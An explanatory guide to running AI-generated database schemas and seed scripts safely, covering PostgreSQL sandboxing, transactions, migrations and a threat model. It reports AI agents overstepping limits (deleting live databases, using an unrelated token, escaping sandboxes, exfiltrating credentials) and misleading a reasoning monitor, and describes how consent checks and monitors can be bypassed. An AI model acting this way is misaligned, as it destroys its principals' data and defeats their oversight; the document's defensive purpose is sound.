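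Generated files should never run under a superuser account. A superuser bypasses every permission check except the right to log in, according to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*. It can also start programs on the server's machine with a form of the `COPY` command. Most installations create a superuser called `postgres`, and tutorials often use it for everything, so it is the account a hurried developer is most likely to have at hand.

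All databases on a server share the same roles. By default, a new role can connect to any of these databases, although it can't read other roles' tables without a grant. If the clinic tested its files on the same server as the live database, the live data would be safe only if that database's permissions were set correctly. A separate server avoids this risk and is easy to add because it can run in another container.

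### A trial load

The host starts an empty PostgreSQL server in a new container that only the host can reach, with 500 MB of scratch space for its data. The server's administrator then creates a role and a throwaway database:

```sql
CREATE ROLE trial_loader LOGIN PASSWORD 'for-this-trial-only';
CREATE DATABASE clinic_trial OWNER trial_loader;

ALTER ROLE trial_loader SET statement_timeout = '30s';
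ALTER ROLE trial_loader SET transaction_timeout = '2min';
```

`trial_loader` can create tables in its own database but can't create other databases or roles. PostgreSQL has no setting for the maximum size of a database, so the size of the scratch space is the limit. If the data fills that space, the load fails but the host's disk is unaffected.

The last two lines set time limits, which PostgreSQL leaves off by default. `statement_timeout` stops any single statement that runs too long, but `seed.py` inserts its 1,208 rows one at a time. If each insertion took just under the 30-second limit, the script could run for about ten hours without being stopped. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes `transaction_timeout` as a limit on the whole transaction, after which the server ends the session.

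Both limits are only session defaults. PostgresAI notes that a connection can raise or remove its own `statement_timeout` with `SET`, so a generated script can too. The timeouts therefore protect the clinic from scripts that are slow by accident. To stop a hostile script, the host must run its own timer and delete the test server when time runs out.

The load itself is one command, in which `TRIAL_URL` holds the address and password of the trial database:

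```bash
psql "$TRIAL_URL" --no-psqlrc --single-transaction --set ON_ERROR_STOP=1 \
  --file checked/schema.sql \
  --command "\copy doctors FROM 'incoming/doctors.csv' WITH (FORMAT csv, HEADER)" \
  --command "\copy patients FROM 'incoming/patients.csv' WITH (FORMAT csv, HEADER)" \
  --command "\copy appointments FROM 'incoming/appointments.csv' WITH (FORMAT csv, HEADER)"
```

The host then tests the schema by trying to insert an appointment with doctor 99, who doesn't exist, which should cause an error. If the clinic's manager has said that a doctor can't see two patients at once, the host also tries a double booking. The current schema accepts it, so the trial fails, and the model gets another turn to add a rule that each combination of doctor and starting time must be unique.

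The host then compares the database with the approved design. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) use a strict comparison of this kind in *Agent-Diff* to grade AI agents on office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They record every table before and after the agent works, and list the rows it added, deleted or changed. Every change must match an expected one or affect only fields they chose to ignore, such as timestamps. An agent that does what the user asked but also deletes an unrelated message fails the task.

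The clinic's database should have three tables with the approved columns, two foreign keys, any rules added since, and 1,208 rows. A fourth table or a missing foreign key means the run failed, even if the row counts are right.

If everything matches, the host deletes the test server, checks that the hash of `schema.sql` has not changed, and runs the file on the real system's server under the role that will own the tables. It does not load the invented patients there.

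### What a transaction can undo

Until a transaction commits, `ROLLBACK` cancels all of its effects on the database. In PostgreSQL this includes creating and deleting tables as well as changing rows, so if a bad date in the last CSV file makes the clinic's load fail, rolling back also removes the three new tables. Other systems differ; MySQL, for example, commits automatically when it reaches a `CREATE TABLE` or `DROP TABLE`, so a load that fails halfway leaves the first half in place.

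`ROLLBACK` cannot undo a transaction that has already committed. Many harmful scripts would commit, because a transaction rolls back automatically only when something fails. For instance, a `seed.py` that empties the tables before filling them commits without an error. A file can also contain its own `COMMIT`, which ends the surrounding transaction early and makes everything before it permanent. The host's parser rejects such a line in `schema.sql`, but a Python script can commit at any point.

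A rollback does not affect anything outside the database. If `seed.py` has deleted a file or sent environment variables to a third party, rolling back its insertions will not restore the file or retract the variables. PostgreSQL also does not allow `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction, so that command takes effect immediately and cannot be rolled back.

### New databases and live ones

Almost any fault in a new database can be fixed by deleting the database and starting again, and some services now make this the normal way to work. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026) describes a command from Prisma, which makes database tools for JavaScript and TypeScript. The command creates a temporary PostgreSQL database that is automatically deleted after 72 hours unless somebody claims it. Sundarani wants agents to apply all of a project's existing migrations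 to such a database, and run the tests there, before they propose a new migration.

An empty database hides some faults, however. Suppose the clinic has used its system for six months and now wants to keep a record of cancelled appointments. The model writes a migration:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ADD COLUMN status TEXT NOT NULL;
```

A migration that requires every appointment to have a status works on an empty table but fails on the live one, because the existing appointments have no status. This failure is fairly harmless because it leaves the database unchanged. A migration that succeeds but deletes data is worse. For example, if the clinic asks to rename `full_name` to `name`, a model or a tool may drop the old column and add a new one. In an empty database the result looks the same as a renamed column, but on the live system it erases every patient's name.

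A rehearsal on a copy of the live data would expose both problems, but the copy contains real medical records, so it needs the same protection as the original and the model shouldn't have access to it. The model does need the current structure, which the host can export without any rows. Some systems also let a model query a working database. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes one whose database driver makes every connection read-only. That suits questions about the data, but a migration has to write to the database, so read-only access can help only while the model is drafting the migration.

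A migration on a live database can also block other users, because many schema changes need a lock that excludes everyone else from the table. If a receptionist is running a long report on `appointments`, the migration waits for it to finish, and every later request for the table queues behind the migration, so the reception desk would see a frozen screen. A short `lock_timeout` makes the migration fail after a few seconds, and the host can try again in the evening.

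### The Prisma reset of July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, according to the developer's Reddit account as retold in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The agent could run commands and fix schema and content problems on its own. About ten minutes later, it reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

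The command responsible was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. If one of them is a folder of migration files, Prisma determines the structure they would produce by running them in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, and inspecting the result. Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow that, so their users supply the address of a spare database, which Prisma clears before each use. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that using the main database's address for the shadow database might delete all the data.

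The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma cleared it and began to rebuild the tables from an outdated migrations folder. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables vanished entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site. (The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* entry describes all 22 tables as dropped, which is consistent with Prisma dropping them and then recreating most of them empty.)

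People also make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes running the same command with the live address and losing every table. The name "diff" probably contributes, since most commands with that name only read data.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

Railway was also the host in a better-known case. Jer Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It searched for another credential and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. It used the token to make a single call to Railway's API, which deleted the volume (the virtual disk) that held the live database. The agent later wrote that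 it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane had made the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Railway largely agrees. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token covered everything in the customer's account and that the screen for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through the API took effect immediately.

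Accounts of the backups differ. Crane reported that they were on the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Jacobs (2026) wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newest usable copy was three months old and that the data since then was permanently lost. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, so the reports of permanent loss are out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

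Customers had no reason to expect such a recovery. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours as well.

The delay would not protect the clinic from a bad seed script, because SQL can empty a database while leaving its volume intact. In May, a Railway customer lost a company's bookings and financial records to a `DROP SCHEMA ... CASCADE` command, which deletes a whole group of tables. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. According to the reply marked as the solution in docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway could not reverse individual SQL commands unless the customer had made backups.

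The best protection against a mistake like that is point-in-time recovery. The server continuously copies its log of changes to separate storage, from which the owner can rebuild the database as it stood just before the harmful command. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends practising a restore and treats a backup as unverified until someone has restored it.

### Which single control would have prevented the losses

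| Control | Prisma reset | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Container without production credentials | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Restricted database account | Prevents it, but also blocks schema repairs | No effect |
| Separate backups | Limit the loss to recent data | Limit the loss to recent data |

Of the three safeguards, only a container without production credentials would have prevented both incidents. The first agent would have had no live database address to pass to Prisma, and the second would have found no token, provided that nobody had mounted the folder containing it. This setup would have been less convenient for the developer in the Prisma case, because the agent could only have written a migration for somebody else to apply.

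A restricted account that did not own the tables would have prevented the Prisma reset, but the developer wanted the agent to repair the schema, which generally requires ownership. Some services don't offer restricted accounts. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that nobody can make a credential read-only or limit it to certain tables on Prisma's own hosted database. At PocketOS, the agent never used the database account. The equivalent control there was a token limited to the test environment, and Railway did offer single-environment tokens.

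Separate backups are the only one of the three controls that still works when the others have failed or don't apply. They don't prevent deletion, and a business may still be without its system for a day or more. The clinic's container never holds the live password, but the host does when it applies an approved migration, so keeping the password out of the container doesn't protect the database at that step. A backup taken immediately before each migration lets the clinic restore data the migration deletes.

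### Prisma's check for AI agents

Eleven months before the July reset, Prisma (2025) released a safeguard against agents that delete databases. From version 6.15.0, its command-line program detects when it has been started by one of several well-known agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI. If the agent tries `prisma migrate reset --force`, which deletes all the data, the command fails and returns instructions to stop, explain the danger to the user and ask for consent. To proceed, the agent must put the user's answer in the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION`.

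The check did not help in July, when the agent ran a different command. Sundarani describes the check as covering only Prisma's own destructive commands, so an agent can still send `DROP TABLE` through any other program. Nothing technical stops an agent from setting the consent variable itself. And if the clinic's host runs a model-written script that calls Prisma, there may be no agent in the environment for the check to detect.

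Madden (2026), who works for Prisma, concedes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that warnings are not enough, because the error messages of many database tools include the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task will often use it. Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database. It also stores a marker in each database that identifies the current version of its schema, and runs a migration only if the marker matches the migration's starting point. That would stop many migrations aimed at the wrong database. Madden adds that no tool can stop a process with the live password from opening its own connection.

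A limit in the database applies to that connection too. PostgreSQL lets a superuser install an event trigger, a function that runs when somebody changes the structure of the database:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_drop() RETURNS event_trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'dropping tables is disabled on this database';
END $$;

CREATE EVENT TRIGGER no_drops ON ddl_command_start
  WHEN TAG IN ('DROP TABLE', 'DROP SCHEMA')
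  EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_drop();
```

This also blocks the tables' owner, which partly makes up for the lack of a privilege that allows changing a table but not deleting it. It would probably have stopped the Prisma reset. An ordinary session can't turn it off by changing a setting, as it could with a timeout. It does not block `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` or the removal of a single column, and it blocks planned drops as well as an agent's mistakes, so an administrator has to disable it whenever the clinic wants to drop a table. Prisma's check is better at explaining the danger and asking the user, and it needs no setup. The clinic could reasonably use both but rely on the database's own limits.

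## Which threats the arrangement assumes and which parts must be trusted

PostgreSQL's event trigger blocks commands to drop a table, whether the agent sending them is careless or hostile. Many of the clinic's other precautions work against only some threats. Anthropic sorts the risks to its products into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Generated database files need a finer division, because a check that catches an honest mistake may miss sabotage, and one that catches a poisoned spreadsheet may miss a poisoned software package.

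### Five sources of harm

A model that makes mistakes is by far the most likely source of trouble. If it wrecks its test database or uses up the container's memory, the only consequence is another run. It can do more harm through the exported files, which might include a schema with no rule against double bookings or a script that empties the tables. Such a model doesn't try to deceive a reviewer, but a wrong schema often looks right, especially when the model reports that all its tests passed. The model's own caution offers little protection against subtle bugs such as a missing foreign key. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 19 models on more than 4,000 cases, in which agents refused risky operations on the operating system more readily than code with a subtle bug.

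Injected text can make a well-behaved model act for an attacker. An instruction in the sample spreadsheet could make the model search the container for passwords, add a line to `seed.py`, or put a comment above that line to reassure the reviewer. Models now resist most such attempts. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The risk is therefore higher if an attacker can submit a new file every day than if they can get only one spreadsheet into the clinic's system.

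A malicious user is hardly a concern while the clinic generates its own database, since its staff can already damage the data directly. The risk is greater if a software company offers the same generator to hundreds of clinics. One customer could write a brief designed to run code on the company's machines or look for other customers' files. That customer could also use the exported files to attack a database server that several customers share, or lie to a reviewer, for instance by claiming that the monthly reports require access to every table.

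A hostile package can do harm even if the model does nothing malicious. If the image includes a doctored copy of Faker, the hostile code runs as soon as `seed.py` imports it and can alter the rows or the test results. A reviewer of the exported script sees only the ordinary line `from faker import Faker`. If someone then installs the same package on the host to run the script, the hostile code runs there too. Exporting the rows instead of the script avoids running the package on the host.

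The hardest case is a model that deliberately works against its operator. It could look for weaknesses in the container, or behave well in every test and cause damage only in the live system. It could also leave out a constraint on purpose, which is hard to tell from a mistake. It has the best chance of misleading a reviewer because it writes the comments, tests and summary that the reviewer reads.

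There is little evidence of hostile models in ordinary use. In a document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception in its monitoring. It did find workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, all aimed at finishing the user's task. But a model can cross a boundary without being hostile. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and they expect more capable models to make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions.

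A contained model can also learn more about its surroundings than its operator may expect. The UK's AI Security Institute asked an agent to explore its own sandbox. The agent worked out which organisation ran it, an employee's full name and the cloud provider from traces in the configuration. The clinic's model could probably learn the clinic's name from the brief alone. That might be enough for it to guess the live server's name, which never appears in the container, and write a line that takes effect only on that server.

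### The five threats and four controls

The table assumes the clinic's strictest set-up: a hardened container with no network, an export limited to a parsed schema and rows, and a database account with rights over one database. "Enforced" means software blocks the action regardless of anyone's intent. "Judgment" means a person or a program has to detect that something is wrong.

| Threat | Container | Egress rules | Export checks | Restricted database account |
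|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Enforced | Enforced, though seldom needed | Enforced for forbidden statements; judgment for missing rules | Enforced for other databases; judgment for wrong rows |
| Injected text | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced for forbidden statements; judgment for misleading text in rows | Enforced for other databases; judgment for false rows |
| Malicious user | Enforced, unless the user can exploit a flaw in the kernel | Enforced | Enforced for forbidden statements; judgment for the purpose of the request | Enforced, if each customer has a separate account |
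| Hostile package | Enforced, until the host installs the same package | Enforced inside the container only | Enforced for forbidden statements; judgment for altered rows | Enforced for other databases, but not for the host's files |
| Model working against its operator | Enforced, unless the model can exploit a flaw in the kernel | Enforced for direct traffic; judgment for data hidden in exported files | Enforced for forbidden statements; judgment for deliberate design faults | Enforced for other databases; judgment for false rows |

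Checking exports requires some judgment whatever the threat, because a parser can determine whether a statement is permitted but not whether the clinic wants the table it creates. Once someone states a rule, software can do part of the checking, as the trial load does for double bookings.

Enforcement also varies in strength. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy project has a scale for this, described in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. A control scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the confined program can ignore it, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the thing it protects isn't in the sandbox.

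The clinic's live password scores 4 because it isn't in the container. Docker's system call filter would score 3, and the export program perhaps 2. An instruction in the brief not to use the internet would score 1 at most.

### The parts that must work

An enforced control is only as reliable as the parts that enforce it. For the clinic, these are:

| Trusted part | What the clinic relies on it for |
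|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor | Upholding all the container's limits |
| Container software | Applying the settings in the `docker run` command |
| Base image | Supplying honest copies of Python, PostgreSQL and the libraries |
| Proxy, if there is one | Restricting destinations and adding the right key |
| Export program | Keeping everything except the approved content off the host |
| Host tools | Reading the model's text without running anything hidden in it |
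| Operator | Mounting the right folder, setting the right options and naming the right database |

People probably overlook the base image more often than the kernel. A tampered image can cause harm even when every boundary and limit works as designed. For example, its copy of PostgreSQL could change rows as the container exports them. The clinic can reduce this risk by choosing an image from a known publisher and specifying it by hash, so that a later download can't differ from the one it tested.

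The operator can undo the other protections with one careless option, such as mounting the Docker socket or the whole project folder. Keeping the `docker run` command in a reviewed script reduces this risk because nobody has to type a dozen options from memory.

Removing a part is better than trusting it. With `--network none`, the clinic doesn't need a proxy, and if it exports rows instead of a script, the host doesn't need a Python interpreter to run the model's code. Some choices, such as a microVM, only replace one trusted part with another.

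In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held, but a proxy written by the company's own engineers failed. This is probably because well-equipped attackers have tried to break the established tools for years, and developers have fixed the flaws that were found. A new proxy built for a single product has had far less of this testing.

The clinic's main custom component is its export program. PostgreSQL's own parser handles the difficult part, interpreting SQL, but the remaining dozen or so lines deserve more testing than anything else in the system. The tests should include one example of every kind of statement the program is supposed to reject and confirm that it rejects them all.

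Anthropic's observation comes from three products and a handful of incidents, so it is only a sensible rule of thumb. Established software can also fail, particularly when its main purpose isn't to contain hostile programs.

### Stolen credentials in 24 of 25 attempts

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, only the model's judgment protected an employee's cloud credentials, and Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 attempts.

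That result contrasts sharply with the 0.1% success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, though the two tests may have used different models. The main difference is that the instruction here came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Twenty-five runs of one prompt don't establish how often such tricks work in general, but the case for environmental limits doesn't depend on that rate. If the agent can't reach the credentials, or the network has no route to the attacker, the theft fails even if the model would comply 24 times in 25.

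Safeguards that depend on recognising bad actions always miss some. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow each command. It catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, which makes it useful as an extra layer of protection.

The clinic could face a similar trick if its manager pasted a consultant's suggested wording into the brief. The container has no valuable credentials to steal and no network to send them over. But the wording could include an instruction to add a harmful line to `seed.py`, and that line would still take effect if the host ran the script.

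A harmful instruction can also spread after the original job ends. When Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt in their internal chat, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. They added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Failed boundaries and missing ones

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that models had reached real systems during security tests, in different ways. OpenAI (2026) reported that models it was testing had left an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and reached systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained access to three organisations' systems after the company wrongly told the models they had no internet access.

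According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested its sandbox, but the models escaped through unknown flaws in the service that supplied it with software packages. Checking the settings again would probably not have prevented this. A second barrier behind the package service might have, and OpenAI is now building controls so that breaking into one service doesn't give access to the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current ones would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

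In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the internet connection open. The only boundary between the exercise and the real world was a sentence in the prompt, which no software enforced. One attempt to connect to an outside address before the tests began could have revealed the mistake.

The open connection affected other companies too. The personal newsletter techtrenches.dev counts nine intrusions through it by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and one true escape, the Hugging Face case. All nine intrusions resulted from one supplier's mistake, so they are weak evidence that models are getting better at breaking out.

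Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a reassessment published in September, it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the intrusions, but it also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had risked real harm to finish a narrow task.

In the same reassessment, Anthropic used a monitor that reads models' reasoning to check the records of the main incidents. It missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. A reviewer who relies on the model's explanation of `schema.sql` could make the same error, so the reviewer should look at the file and the test results before reading the explanation.

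Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence. A later review of its internal tests found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software, but found various configuration mistakes that models had used. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment that may be false.

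The clinic can verify its own container with two commands. The address here stands for an outside server that the clinic knows is running:

```bash
check='import socket; socket.create_connection(("203.0.113.10", 443), timeout=3)'

python3 -c "$check" || exit 1                    # the host should connect
docker exec "$box" python -c "$check" && exit 1  # the container should not
```

The first command confirms that the server is up, since otherwise a failed connection from the container would prove nothing. The second stops the job if the container can also connect. This is enough to catch a missing `--network none`, but a proxy with a list of permitted destinations would need many more tests.

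Anthropic also advises partners to confirm that each task is possible, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI's investigation supports this, finding that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another during the incident came from a group that none of its models had ever solved. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had also run into an obstacle before it looked for another credential. If the clinic's image lacks PostgreSQL, the model should be able to report the problem and stop, and its instructions should say that this is acceptable.

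### Whether stronger models make containers inadequate

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that models can escape containers. The researchers built 18 deliberately weakened containers and asked models to get out. The models in the original study never solved the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The researchers recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

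There is a good deal of truth in the usual reply that these are failures of configuration. According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, poorly built sandboxes are easy to leave, and the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a proper one. All of Marchand and colleagues' tasks use known weaknesses, which careful settings or timely updates can remove. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that the common mistakes, such as exposing the Docker socket, arise easily in developers' tools and quickly built prototypes. The clinic's command avoids those mistakes, and its model runs as an ordinary user, whereas the models in most of the tests had root access inside the container.

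But good configuration can't remove a flaw that nobody has found yet, and OpenAI's incident involved such a flaw. Also, by the TechRadar article's own account, the public reports omit most of the information needed to score OpenAI's sandbox, which weakens the article's claim that the sandbox was badly built.

Models are also improving quickly at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, but the repairs help only if defenders install them.

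Most of the known incidents therefore came from poor configuration, but that is not a good reason to rely on a shared kernel against a capable and determined attacker. A company that runs code for hostile customers should use a microVM. For the clinic's own job, a hardened and updated container is probably adequate, since the model's task is achievable and the container holds nothing worth stealing. A model acting to harm the clinic would have little need to attack the kernel, because it could put harmful code in a file that the host would later run.

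A model's willingness to escape is separate from its ability to do so, and recent results on willingness are encouraging. For its November 2026 release, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and tested them on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, the most capable model in the comparison, had the lowest rate of using credentials or files from outside the sandbox, at 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

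Other tests show similarly wide differences between models. In another July incident, Mythos 5 unsuccessfully attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test that had deliberately allowed internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack again in 83% of replays from a chosen point, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. In Anthropic's simulation of its own most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. A low score in one set of scenarios evidently doesn't guarantee a low score in another.

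Researchers can use a weakened sandbox to study what a model does when it has a way out, but not to test whether a well-built container would hold. Marchand and colleagues also explicitly told their models to escape and did not monitor for intrusions, so the models' success rates don't predict what would happen in a monitored system.

Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. It voiced that suspicion more often than most other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of its behavioural audits, the model's internal state suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can say how far the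 3.1% would rise or fall in real work.

The sandbox tests also count only escape attempts, so a model that stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a harmful line into `seed.py` would have had a perfect score.
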